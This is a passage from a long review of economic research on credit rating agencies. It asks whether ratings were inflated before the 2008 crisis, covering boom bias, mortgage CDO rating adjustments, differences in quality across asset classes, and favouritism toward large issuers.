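Both findings can be true, because an analyst can work hard to impress the whole market and still favor one prospective employer. Kempf's evidence weakens the argument that the hope of a bank job corrupts ratings generally. But it fits Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's concern about skill. If banks hire the most accurate analysts, heavy hiring in a boom leaves the agencies with less accurate ones.

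### Mortgage bonds before the crash

Safer loans justify a larger AAA tranche, so a direct test has to separate their effect from that of looser rating standards. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, ran such a test on 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90 per cent of those issued. The deals contained 12.1 million loans. Alt-A borrowers had better credit scores than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of income.

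They measured strictness by the size of the cushion beneath the AAA bonds, and estimated how risky each pool would have looked when the agencies rated it. For each half-year of deals, they fitted a model of mortgage defaults using only data available three months before the period began, and only the kinds of information the agencies used. Later knowledge of the crash could therefore affect the estimates only through the model's design. They also accounted for bond insurance, interest income left over to absorb losses, and how widely the loans were spread across the United States.

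The unadjusted cushions grew from 2001 to the end of 2004, especially in subprime deals, and then stayed roughly level until mid-2007, which does not look like a collapse in standards. A Moody's executive, Michael Kanef, told the Senate that the agency had raised its loss expectations and the protection it required by about 30 per cent between 2003 and 2006.

The loans, however, were getting worse. After adjusting for risk, Ashcraft and colleagues found that cushions grew until 2004 and then shrank between early 2005 and mid-2007, by 13 percentage points in subprime deals and 3 points in Alt-A deals. The cushion averaged 17.6 per cent of a subprime deal and 6.9 per cent of an Alt-A deal over the whole period. The researchers describe both declines as around half the average, which roughly fits the Alt-A figure but not the subprime one, so the direction of the subprime change is more certain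 than its size.

Slower growth in house prices accounts for about half of the decline in standards, because it made new loans riskier and the agencies did not ask for larger cushions against losses. But standards fell even when Ashcraft and colleagues held house-price growth fixed, and the agencies' own models relied on recent price trends. Both facts weaken the defence that agencies try to look past temporary swings in the economy.

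Slow learning by the agencies is a better rival explanation. Many loans from 2001 and 2002 defaulted early, which could have made the agencies stricter for the next few years. Few loans from 2003 to 2005 defaulted early, which could have made them relax. This would explain why standards rose before they fell. The boom theory explains only the fall, which coincided with the peak in business, when about 250 new deals appeared each quarter.

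Testimony from Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage ratings, supports the idea that agencies underspent on accuracy. He described a new rating model based on more loans and more recent default records. S&P repeatedly delayed adopting it in 2004 and 2005 and never fully did so. Raiter thought the model would have required much larger cushions against losses for the riskiest deals of 2005 to 2007. Because S&P had a better model available, ignorance cannot fully explain its poor ratings, though his account does not establish why the company failed to adopt it.

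Some of the rating errors had little to do with the boom. Among deals with the same cushions, those with riskier loans by observable measures had more early defaults, and so did those with many loans lacking proof of income. Ashcraft and colleagues found this pattern in deals from every year starting in 2001. The pattern grew stronger in subprime deals during the boom, but the change in Alt-A deals was too small to be statistically reliable.

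Investors did little to correct the agencies. In *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) presented preliminary evidence that prices followed ratings closely, even after controlling for details of the loans and securities. The part of the ratings that those details could not explain was much worse at predicting defaults. An agency could therefore loosen its standards without making its ratings less valuable to issuers, at least until the losses arrived.

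Looser standards did not necessarily cause large losses for holders of AAA bonds. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, a 2018 working paper, puts the average loss on AAA mortgage securities at 2.3 per cent by 2013 and calls their misrating modest. Subprime AAA bonds did particularly well, and those issued in later years performed no worse than earlier ones, which was not true of the other securities. A loss of 2.3 per cent is still far above Moody's benchmark for its top grade, but that benchmark is an average, and losses from a single crash are a poor test of it.

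### Boom bias in corporate ratings

Corporate bonds allow a test over a longer period. *Is There a "Boom Bias" in Agency Ratings?* (Dilly and Mählmann, 2016) compares ratings from booms with other ratings in three ways. An earlier version, in *Three Essays on Rating Quality* (Dilly, 2014), uses a sample of almost 10,000 US corporate bonds issued between 1990 and 2007.

The first test compared each new rating with the bond's yield spread, the extra interest investors demand for its risk. In booms, the agencies were systematically more optimistic than the spreads implied. This result is harder to dismiss because investors also tend to be optimistic in booms and accept lower spreads, which should make ratings look pessimistic by comparison.

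Ratings issued in booms also led to more downgrades. This evidence is weaker, because a bond issued in a boom often has to survive the slump that follows, when even an honest rating might need lowering. The third comparison avoids that problem because it compares the agencies' ratings with "conflicts-free" ones for the same period. Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, supplied historical ratings for the research. Ratings from agencies with a conflict of interest were again too high in booms.

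Dilly and Mählmann attributed the bias to the agencies' conflicts of interest, having concluded that neither changes in companies' creditworthiness nor competition explained it. Their evidence is the most direct support for the theory outside mortgages, though their 18-year sample contains only a few booms.

The same pair also found that an outside check can improve ratings. In a companion paper in *Three Essays on Rating Quality*, they examined more than 4,000 corporate bond issues, some from companies with actively traded credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against a borrower's default. A swap's price gives investors a running estimate of risk to compare with the rating. Ratings of bonds from companies with these swaps predicted defaults better and responded sooner to changes in credit quality. When investors can spot an error before any default, the agency is more likely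 to be exposed, a risk that a boom otherwise lowers.

Other tests give the theory less support. Viegas de Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014), in *The stability and accuracy of credit ratings*, studied all the long-term ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to American non-financial companies from 1994 to 2011. They counted ratings as more accurate when defaults were more concentrated among the lowest-rated companies. This measures how well an agency ranks companies, but not whether its ratings are too high overall. They found some evidence that accuracy was higher towards the end of recessions, as Bar-Isaac and Shapiro would predict.

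But the agencies changed many more ratings in bad times, mostly downwards, and ratings were no more accurate in periods with more changes. The changes also tended to come just before companies issued more bonds. Viegas de Carvalho and colleagues suggest that agencies downgrade partly to remind investors that they are watching, when this will impress the next paying clients. A burst of strictness in a slump may therefore help agencies win business without reflecting better analysis.

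*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) suggests that some favouritism does not depend on the economic cycle. It examines loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but one to A− would have added up to $225,000 a year in interest. Disney, the agency's client, therefore cared much more about the second downgrade than the first.

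Agencies were less willing to downgrade a borrower when doing so would cost it more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, or 26 per cent of the average rate. The pattern also held within the same loan over time, so it is hard to explain by the kind of company that chooses such a contract. Herpfer and Maturana found that it stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016, through a boom, a crash and a recovery. Agencies in this market evidently favoured the companies that paid them outside booms too, although the study covered downgrades of existing clients, so new ratings could still follow the cycle.

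### Decades of stricter corporate ratings

Corporate ratings seem to have become harsher over the long run. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, estimated that a company with the same characteristics would have received a rating three notches lower in 2009 than in 1985 (one notch is a step such as A to A−). They thought the change was not fully justified, because defaults had fallen over the period. Investors partly allowed for this by charging the affected companies less interest than others with the same rating.

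*Rating Inflation versus Deflation* (Chen, Gu and Yao, 2013) lists several earlier studies with similar results, one going back to 1978. The trend is still disputed. According to Ashcraft and colleagues, Amato and Furfine, whose study is on that list, argued that the tightening largely disappears with proper controls for each company's risk. Krystyniak and Staneva (2024) use "myth" in the title of their paper on the subject.

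Ratings can be loose in booms even if standards tighten over the long run. A tightening of three notches over 24 years averages an eighth of a notch a year, and an agency could easily fall behind that trend in good years and catch up in bad ones. Chen and colleagues explain why this might happen. In their model, an opportunistic agency gives good ratings to bad securities when defaults are unlikely. When defaults are likely, it may refuse good ratings even to securities it believes are sound, because one failure could ruin its reputation. Ratings are then too generous in booms and too harsh in slumps, so strict ratings in a slump would not show that an agency is accurate.

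The timing of the corporate trend is harder to fit to the theory. Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, found that standards tightened for investment-grade companies and loosened for speculative-grade companies between 1985 and 2002. In 2002 the agencies became stricter with both groups, which by 2007 had lowered the rating of a company with unchanged characteristics by about one and a half notches. Over the last two and a half of those years, the same agencies let the cushions in mortgage deals shrink relative to the risk. They faced the same economy in both markets and competed with the same banks for staff, so the boom alone cannot explain why only their mortgage standards fell.

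## How rating quality differed between types of bond before 2008

Rating agencies told investors that a given rating meant roughly the same risk on any kind of bond. Hunt quotes a guide in which S&P compared a hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 A-rated bank bonds with one of 10,000 A-rated securities backed by commercial mortgages. S&P did not promise equal numbers of defaults, but it saw a good chance that average defaults over the long run would be "broadly similar". The main exception was American municipal bonds, on which an A indicated a much lower risk of default than on corporate bonds.

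The agencies' claim that they rated all bonds on a single scale helped them extend the trust they had earned in corporate bonds to newer markets. It also suited bank regulators, who could set capital requirements from the letter grade alone if each grade meant the same thing for every type of bond.

### Default rates behind the same letter

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017), in *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes*, tested the claim with Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. They had complete data for most types of bond but only a sample of municipal bonds. They used several measures because each one misses something. A default rate describes a single grade. An accuracy ratio covers all the grades and shows how well an agency ranked bonds by risk, with zero meaning no better than random. But an agency can rank bonds well and still rate all of them too generously, so they also compared downgrades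 with upgrades. The figures in the table come from a summary of the study by the Review of Finance, which published it.

| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all grades | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated bonds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 | 12.39 |
| Municipal | 0% | 0.44 | −48.11 |
| Sovereign | 0% | 0.36 | −17.71 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 | −2.25 |
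| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 | 36.39 |

On these figures, an A-rated structured bond was about 53 times as likely to default as an A-rated corporate bond. The exact multiple is uncertain, because *All credit ratings not created equal*, Rice University's 2011 account of an earlier version of the study, gives default rates of 27.2 per cent for structured bonds and 1.83 per cent for corporate bonds, a multiple of about 15. Both versions contradict the claim that an A rating meant much the same thing for every type of bond.

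The earlier version also counted downgrades. Within five years, Moody's downgraded 33.3 per cent of A-rated structured bonds, 27.4 per cent of corporate bonds and 6.1 per cent of municipal bonds. Structured and corporate bonds look fairly similar on this measure, but it counts a one-notch downgrade the same as a fall from A to default.

Timing may explain some of the differences in rating quality, because agencies rated many structured bonds shortly before the crash. Cornaggia and colleagues found that the differences remained after they controlled for each bond's issue date, size, coupon and maturity. The differences in rating changes were largest in 2007–2010 but also appeared in other years. The controls only partly correct for the crash's effect, because it began in housing and a mortgage bond was therefore more exposed to it than a corporate bond issued on the same day.

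Cornaggia and colleagues thought conflicts of interest contributed to the differences between types of bond, because ratings were most generous where the agencies earned the most. In 2005 structured finance brought in 2.5 times as much rating revenue as corporate bonds. The researchers doubted that the difficulty of analysing structured bonds explained the pattern, since municipal and sovereign bonds are also hard to analyse but received harsher ratings. The published article also gives weight to differences in the underlying risks. A comparison of five broad types of bond can't separate the effect of revenue from that of other distinctive features of structured finance, such as its short record and dependence on house prices.

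### Which loans were behind the downgrades

Structured finance securities were backed by car loans, student loans and office buildings as well as homes, and their ratings did not all fail together. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, sorted Moody's downgrades by the type of loan behind each tranche. In 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, more than 60 per cent of the downgrades were of securities backed by first mortgages on homes or home equity loans, a category that included many subprime mortgages. Securities backed by commercial mortgages accounted for about 1 per cent.

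Issuers paid for the ratings on commercial mortgage securities too, and divided these securities into tranches in much the same way. Neither practice alone can therefore explain the early downgrades. But the data stop in September 2008, so they show only which ratings failed first.

The downgrades of structured tranches were also unusually severe. In 2007 Moody's downgraded about 7 per cent of them, by an average of 4.7 notches at a time, and the average rose to 5.6 notches in 2008. In 2002, a bad year for companies, it downgraded 30 per cent of its corporate bonds, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. AAA was the most common starting grade among structured tranches that eventually fell eight notches or more.

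Some of the worst downgrades hit CDOs that held other structured securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined the contents of 534 of these CDOs, issued between 2005 and 2007. The average one held about 150 securities but was poorly diversified. About 70 per cent of its assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19 per cent were tranches of other CDOs that also depended on housing. About three quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. By February 2009, financial institutions had written down $218 billion on such CDOs, or 42 per cent of all their write-downs in the crisis.

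The agencies had seen a smaller failure of this kind a few years earlier. Collateralized bond obligations, which are CDOs backed mainly by junk bonds, suffered heavy downgrades in 2002 and 2003. New issues in 2003 fell to 2.4 per cent of their 2000 peak and later recovered to only 11 per cent of it. Investors had evidently lost confidence in the product, but they kept buying other CDOs rated by the same agencies.

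### AAA tranches larger than the agency's model allowed

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009 working paper, published in 2012) compared an agency's ratings with the results of its own model. This comparison gives better evidence of what the agency believed when it issued the ratings than defaults and downgrades, which show only that ratings were wrong. The working paper covers 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies, which Griffin and Tang did not name.

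The agency's model simulated losses on a CDO's assets many times, allowing for defaults that occur together. It then found the loss that the assets should exceed no more often than the AAA standard allowed. Fitch, for example, allowed a probability of 0.08 per cent over seven years. If the corresponding loss was 30 per cent of the assets, the model supported a AAA tranche of up to 70 per cent. Griffin and Tang called the difference between this figure and the actual size of the AAA tranche an "adjustment".

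On average, the model supported a AAA tranche of 63.4 per cent and the agency approved one of 75.5 per cent, an adjustment of 12.1 percentage points. The agency approved more than the model supported for 84 per cent of the CDOs. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed least:

| CDOs grouped by how much AAA the model supported | Model's AAA share | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
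| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| All CDOs | 63.4% | 12.1 points | 75.5% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

A CDO with riskier or more closely linked assets should have had a much smaller AAA tranche, but the adjustments removed much of that difference. They were smallest in 2003 and 2004 and then grew every year, reaching an average of 18.2 points in 2007.

Griffin and Tang tested whether agencies could defend the adjustments as a committee's judgement about relevant facts that the model left out. They examined facts that agencies said they considered, including the manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit lines, and none explained much of the variation in the adjustments. For 408 CDOs, they also had a separate simulation of the payments each tranche would receive. CDOs that did better in the simulation tended to receive smaller adjustments, the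 opposite of what we would expect if the simulation had justified them.

Later downgrades are also evidence against the committees' judgement. AAA tranches of CDOs with larger adjustments had suffered more severe downgrades by July 2009, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the larger adjustments had reflected some hidden strength in the CDOs, these tranches should have done no worse than others. Griffin and Tang's most cautious estimate implies that an average-sized adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about a quarter. An unmeasured factor could still explain both the adjustments and the downgrades, but it would have to have made the CDOs riskier and also led the agency to rate them more generously.

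Griffin and Tang also found that the agency was not applying its own published AAA standard. Until the end of March 2007, about 92 per cent of the AAA ratings met only the default standard for AA. From April, most new CDOs met the AAA standard, while the agency continued to assess older CDOs by the looser one. They found no announcement of a change. Using the looser standard added only 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA tranche. But a mistaken housing forecast can't explain why the agency used it, because the agency had chosen and published the AAA standard itself.

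For grades of BBB and below, however, the agency's actual standard was stricter than the published one. That is odd if the agency was simply trying to please issuers, although these grades made up only 5 per cent of the rated value. Griffin and Tang estimated that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have earned an average rating of BBB and been worth about $86 billion less. That estimate relies on their own simplified version of the agency's model.

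The larger problem with mortgage CDOs was probably the information that went into the model, including the ratings of the mortgage bonds themselves. The adjustments do not explain why these CDOs did so badly. They averaged only 8.1 points for CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage securities, yet 78.6 per cent of those CDOs' AAA tranches had been downgraded by July 2009. For CDOs backed by company loans, the average adjustment was 16 points and 30 per cent of AAA tranches had been downgraded.

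### Two departments with the same model

A second study, Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the estimates that two departments of one agency had entered into the same model for 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007. The ratings department dealt with the banks and set the initial rating. The surveillance department then monitored the CDO and had less contact with clients. The study included only CDOs whose first surveillance report appeared within 180 days of the rating.

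The surveillance department was more pessimistic. Its estimate of how closely defaults were linked was 14.9 per cent higher on average. It rated the quality of the assets at least one notch lower for 36.8 per cent of the CDOs, and at least one notch higher for 9.9 per cent. Together, these differences raised the loss that a AAA tranche had to withstand from 32.5 to about 34 per cent of the assets.

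The two departments' assessments differed even for CDOs that had bought all or nearly all of their assets. The differences therefore can't be fully explained by the fact that some CDOs were still buying assets when they were rated, which means the departments may have assessed different assets. Bad news from the mortgage market in 2007 can't be the whole explanation either, because the departments had already disagreed before then.

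AAA tranches later suffered more severe downgrades where the surveillance department had estimated a stronger link between defaults. An average-sized difference raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by only about 9 per cent, and the department's lower opinion of asset quality did not predict downgrades. Still, the better forecasts came from a department that reputedly had fewer staff and lower pay.

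The agency's response is more revealing than the size of the disagreement. Using the surveillance department's figures, Griffin and Tang found that 19.7 per cent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer passed the agency's test for that grade, yet the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the date of the first surveillance report. Leaving those ratings in place comes close to rating inflation. It does not prove that the ratings department was dishonest at the start, since its analysts may have believed their more optimistic estimates. A rating committee also needs some time to act on a new report.

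### How far honest error can go

Simulations by Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford showed that a small mistake about how defaults are linked can produce a very large mistake in a AAA rating. *Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) cites these simulations to explain how analysts who differ slightly about a pool could differ widely about its rating.

Suppose a CDO holds the BBB tranches of 100 mortgage pools. Each tranche has a 5 per cent chance of total loss, and the CDO's AAA holders lose money only if more than 20 of the tranches fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about one in 50 million.

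Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that house prices fall nationally, and that each tranche has a 50 per cent chance of failing if they do. The risk at other times is slightly below 5 per cent, so each tranche's overall chance of failing is still 5 per cent. If house prices fall nationally, more than 20 tranches will almost certainly fail, so the chance of a loss to AAA holders is about one in 50. Two analysts with the same view of every mortgage bond in the CDO could therefore differ by a factor of a million in their estimates of the risk to its AAA holders.

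This makes honest error a plausible explanation for the failure of mortgage CDOs. An agency could have had good data on individual pools and very little on national falls in house prices. Benmelech and Dlugosz also thought overreliance on such models was one of the main causes of the collapse. They found that S&P and Fitch gave the same initial grade to 81 per cent of the tranches that both rated, which is what we would expect if the agencies shared a mistaken view of housing. But their grades might also have matched if each agency had loosened its model to keep up with the others.

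Specialists had warned about the weakness in the models before S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai wrote in 2003 that the standard methods ignored how economic shocks cause many borrowers to default together. Until December 2005, S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Analysts at Wachovia called this "outdated and implausible" and were not surprised that S&P dominated that part of the market.

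In a 2018 working paper, Ospina and Uhlig found that AAA mortgage bonds lost 2.3 per cent on average, much less than the number of downgrades might suggest. This is consistent with the 27 per cent default rate among A-rated structured bonds, because lower tranches absorb losses first.

The small losses are good evidence that the agencies did not misjudge most AAA mortgage bonds' protection against losses as badly as critics assumed in 2008. They are also a reason for caution about studies that use downgrades to measure failure. A downgrade is a new opinion from the same agency, and an agency under public attack may overreact. But we cannot infer from losses on ordinary mortgage bonds how CDOs built from their lower tranches performed.

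Honest mistakes about housing therefore seem to explain the scale of the losses on mortgage CDOs better than inflated ratings do. They do not explain why AAA tranches were larger than the agency's model supported, or why an AA standard was used for AAA ratings. Those are the stronger signs of inflation, and Griffin and Tang found them in all types of CDO, including those with fewer downgrades.

### Why reputation may have protected corporate ratings better

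Hunt and Elamin offer different reasons why reputation might discipline corporate ratings but not structured ones. Hunt argues that an agency has no reputation to lose on a product it has never rated. In his example, a good rating is worth $1,000 to an investor, a bad one does $500 of harm, and there is a 75 per cent chance that the agency knows how to rate the new product. The investor should therefore be willing to pay up to $625. An agency that knows its ratings will be poor can still sell them until the results appear, but earns nothing if it refuses. Elamin emphasises whether anyone can check the rating. Investors can compare a company's rating with its published accounts, but prospectuses for structured products often contained little information about the individual loans. In Elamin's model, an agency that values future business enough will report truthfully if outsiders sometimes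 verify its ratings. If they never do, it will not be fully truthful, however much it values future business. Hunt's argument depends on poor ratings of new products doing little harm to an agency's older business. Moody's revenue gives that assumption some support, since its income from structured finance fell sharply after the crisis while its other rating income dipped only slightly and then grew, but revenue is an imperfect measure of trust because of the regulatory licence.

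## Whether large issuers received more favourable ratings

Rating agencies had thousands of corporate clients but depended on far fewer for their structured-finance business. A 2008 report by the Securities and Exchange Commission, cited in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), found that 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the subprime RMBS deals in its sample, by both number and value. For CDOs of subprime debt, 11 arrangers accounted for 92 per cent of the deals and 80 per cent of the value.

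The issuers that sold the bonds were nearly as concentrated. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, counted private mortgage deals, which lacked the backing of government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae. The ten largest issuers sold between 55 and 68 per cent of these deals in every year from 2000 to 2006. The mortgage lender Countrywide, Lehman Brothers and the finance arm of General Motors were among the ten every year. By the peak of the market, structured finance brought in more revenue than corporate bonds, so losing one of these clients would have hurt an agency's income.

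### A reputation for leniency

Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, argues that a rating agency has reason to maintain a reputation for credibility among investors and for leniency among issuers. Where there are few issuers, the agency may inflate ratings to build this "double reputation".

An agency can hardly sign a contract promising inflated ratings, so issuers have to learn from experience how lenient it is. They can judge this well because an issuer usually knows more about its loans than investors do, and it may know how large a AAA tranche the agency's model or a rival agency would have allowed. If a weak pool receives a good rating, the issuer can recognise the favour immediately, while investors may never notice it.

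But a reputation for leniency is valuable only if the issuers that know about it come back. Suppose inflating a rating earns an agency an extra 3 today, and the risk of losing investors' trust costs it 9, as in the honesty condition. Suppose also that an issuer that has received a favour brings the agency an extra profit of 1 per deal over the following year. The agency rates 120 deals a year, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

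If the deals come from 1,200 issuers, each issuer returns about once in ten years. Inflating a rating for one of them then brings in an expected 0.1 next year, worth 0.09 today, and the total gain of 3.09 is too small to justify the risk. If the deals come from 12 issuers, each brings ten deals a year. The later business is then worth 9 today, so the total gain is 12 and the agency inflates the rating. The agency rates the same number of deals and faces the same risk of exposure in both cases.

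Repeat business is supposed to keep advisers honest because clients can punish them later. Rating agencies' repeat clients are the issuers, who punish strictness. If an agency refuses to inflate a rating for one of the 12 large issuers, it loses the fee and leads that issuer to expect more refusals on its next ten deals. The agency also needs investors' trust, so it does best by giving issuers favours they will notice without investors noticing too.

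Frenkel uses this to explain why ratings of RMBS and CDOs in particular were inflated. But structured finance also differed from corporate bonds in other ways, so a more direct test is whether large issuers received more favourable ratings than small ones within the same market. Bolton and colleagues' model predicts that they would, because an agency has more reason to inflate ratings for an issuer that returns often or sells larger issues.

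### Yields and prices on large issuers' bonds

He, Qian and Strahan ran this test on private mortgage bonds from 2000 to 2006. They measured an issuer's size by its share of the number of deals sold in the previous year, and compared the share of each deal rated AAA, the yield investors demanded, and the fall in prices by April 2009. The table compares an issuer with a tenth of the market to a very small one. The yield and price figures are for a boom year such as 2006, and the AAA figures are for the whole period.

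| Outcome for the large issuer | Comparing different issuers | Comparing the same issuer over time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the deal rated AAA | 1.5 to 2 points higher | No reliable difference |
| Yield spread, AAA tranches | About 13% higher | About 10% higher |
| Yield spread, lower tranches | About 10% higher | About 17% higher |
| Price fall, AAA tranches | About 10 points more | No reliable difference |
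| Price fall, lower tranches | About 11 points more | Also larger |

The estimates in the last column control for lasting differences between issuers, such as a habit of making riskier loans. This makes an effect of issuer size hard to detect, because the biggest issuers stayed big and their market shares varied little. The yield gap is the most dependable result because it holds with this control for both kinds of tranche.

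In a study by He and colleagues, investors demanded about 15 basis points more from large issuers for a given rating during the boom, compared with an average spread of 147 basis points. On $500 million of bonds, that is $750,000 a year in extra interest. They found no significant gap outside the boom years, and the boom-year gap remained when they accounted for the complexity of the deals and for banks' efforts to reduce their capital requirements.

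The unadjusted differences were larger. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) reports that the median AAA share in 2000 was just above 96 per cent for both large and small issuers. By 2006 it had fallen for both groups, but the median for large issuers was about 10 points higher. By April 2009, prices of AAA tranches issued in 2004–2006 had fallen by 15 points more for large issuers than for small ones. Across tranches of all grades, the median fall was 54 per cent for large issuers and 37 per cent for small ones.

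When He and colleagues also ranked the lead underwriters, they found that the effect on performance came mostly through large issuers. This fits the bargaining explanation less well, because if underwriters chose the agencies, we might expect underwriter size to matter at least as much. But the two groups overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Why the bias could persist after investors noticed it

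The yield gap implies that some investors suspected large issuers' ratings were too generous. If all investors had fully corrected for the inflated ratings, an issuer would have gained little from them, because higher interest would have cancelled the benefit. The bias could continue anyway, for several reasons.

A buyer who demanded an extra 15 basis points from Countrywide did not change the rating agency's fee, so the agency would have suffered only if issuers had looked for a stricter one. Research by He and colleagues found that all three main agencies were more optimistic about large issuers' bonds, so none of the three was an obviously stricter choice for a large issuer.

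Many buyers also had little reason to investigate whether a rating was accurate. Bolton and colleagues give the example of pension fund managers, whose pay may depend only slightly on their investments' returns. Hedge fund managers have more reason to investigate because their income depends more on returns. If both kinds of investor buy bonds, the price can reflect some suspicion while the inflated rating still helps the issuer sell to trusting investors.

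Even an investor who knew a rating was too high could benefit from it. A bank that had to hold little capital against AAA bonds could buy an overrated one, collect the extra interest and still meet the capital rules. Efing and Hau (2013), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, point out that such a buyer may be "complicit and fully informed about the rating error". The regulatory licence therefore gives some sophisticated investors a reason not to punish the agency.

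The discount may also have been too small. The average tranche had an expected life of 5.6 years, so an extra 15 basis points of interest a year adds up to about 0.8 per cent of the investment. Large issuers' tranches from the boom fell by about 10 points more than comparable ones in the crash. Roughly, the extra interest was fair compensation only if investors put the chance of such a crash at about one in twelve or less. This comparison is harsh because it uses prices from April 2009, which reflected panic as well as expected losses. Most AAA mortgage bonds eventually lost much less than those prices suggested.

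He and colleagues tested whether initial yields already reflected the risk. Controlling for those yields slightly weakened the link between issuer size and later price falls for AAA tranches, but not for lower-rated ones. Investors had evidently priced in only a small part of the later falls.

### Whether large issuers had different loans

The evidence doesn't support the explanation that large issuers received larger AAA tranches because their loans were safer. If the loans had been safer, investors would have demanded less interest from large issuers, and the bonds should have held up better in the crash, but neither happened. Large issuers' pools were also slightly less diversified. In the boom years, 47 per cent of their loans, compared with 45 per cent of small issuers' loans, came from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where house prices rose and fell most.

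He and colleagues also considered whether small issuers had moved into the riskiest subprime loans, which would have justified their smaller AAA tranches. They thought this unlikely because the five largest issuers of 2006 all failed in the crisis. Those failures are weak evidence about the quality of the bonds, since a lender can fail because of loans it kept or because it runs out of short-term funding.

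A more serious possibility is that large issuers' loans were riskier in a way that ratings were not meant to measure. Suppose two bonds each have a 1 per cent chance of default, but one could fail at any time and the other would fail only in a national slump. An agency that grades the probability of default should give both the same rating. Investors would still demand more interest on the second bond, because it would lose money when they could least afford it. Its price would also fall further in a crash. Efing and Hau note that such a difference could explain the yield gap without favouritism. It could also explain the later price falls. But it would have to explain why the yield gap appeared only in the boom. One possible reason is that large issuers changed the kinds of loans they sold in those years.

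He and colleagues suspect that large issuers' pools were worse in ways their data did not capture, but they see this as a consequence of favouritism. An issuer that can get a good rating for poor loans has more reason to include them in its deals. However, yields and prices would look the same if the agencies had simply failed to notice that large issuers' loans were worse, so they are not enough alone to establish favouritism.

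Efing and Hau examined the ratings of 726 European deals from 1999 to 2011. They converted each grade into the spread, or extra interest, that bonds with that grade typically paid, then averaged the spreads across a deal's tranches, weighted by size. A lower score means a more favourable rating. For example, a deal with two equal tranches rated A and BBB, which have typical spreads of 26.4 and 78 basis points, scores 52.2. If another agency rates the second tranche BBB+, with a typical spread of 71.8, its score for the deal is 49.1.

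They then measured how much business each issuer had brought to each agency that year. This let them compare the same issuer's dealings with different agencies, while controlling for its general reputation and creditworthiness. They also controlled for reserves, guarantees and the share of loans that were at least 90 days late nine months after the deal closed.

Issuers received better ratings from agencies to which they brought more business. Efing and Hau estimate that a two-standard-deviation increase in business, roughly nineteenfold, gave the average deal a lower, more favourable score, by 75 per cent or 9 basis points. They measured the score in logarithms, and an exact conversion gives a smaller effect of 6 to 7 basis points, about half of the average score of 12 basis points.

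The pattern was about twice as strong for the riskiest tenth of deals, where favours would have been worth most, as for the rest. An upgrade from BBB+ to A− saved an issuer about 44 basis points in interest, compared with 18 for an upgrade from A+ to AA−. The pattern came mostly from the boom years of 2004–2006 and was not statistically significant before or after them.

Safer loans are also unlikely to explain why S&P and Fitch approved larger AAA tranches for their biggest clients. In Efing and Hau's data, more than 2 per cent of the loans in deals from the agencies' top 5 per cent of clients were seriously late, compared with about 1.5 per cent across all the deals the agencies rated.

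This is better evidence of favouritism than the yield gap, because it doesn't depend on how investors price risk. But it may partly reflect issuers' choice of agency. Efing and Hau measured business in the same year as the ratings, so an issuer that took its deals to whichever agency was already most generous would produce the same correlation. The study by He and colleagues used market share from the previous year, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, since an issuer that got generous ratings last year may have grown because of them.

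### Long relationships with companies

Companies that issue ordinary bonds also return to the same agencies. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, studied 1,263 American companies that S&P rated between 1986 and 2005. Companies that had been with S&P for 11 years were rated 0.61 notches higher, on average, than companies in their first year, after adjusting for differences in age, size, debt, profits and other factors.

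Mählmann found that companies with longer agency relationships were no less likely to default than others with the same observable characteristics. They should have been less likely to default if their higher ratings reflected good things the agencies had learned over the years that didn't appear in the companies' accounts. Investors also demanded higher yields on these companies' bonds than on similarly rated ones, and S&P was more likely to downgrade the bonds after issue. The benefit of a long relationship was larger for companies whose prospects were about to worsen, which had most to gain from an inflated rating.

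Mählmann offers two explanations that his data cannot separate. S&P may have been lenient towards clients that brought it regular business, or companies may have learned which private information to share and how to argue against an unwelcome rating. Mählmann also cites a 2008 survey of investment professionals in which 11 per cent said they had seen an agency change a rating because an issuer or underwriter objected. The survey doesn't show whether large or long-standing clients were more successful.

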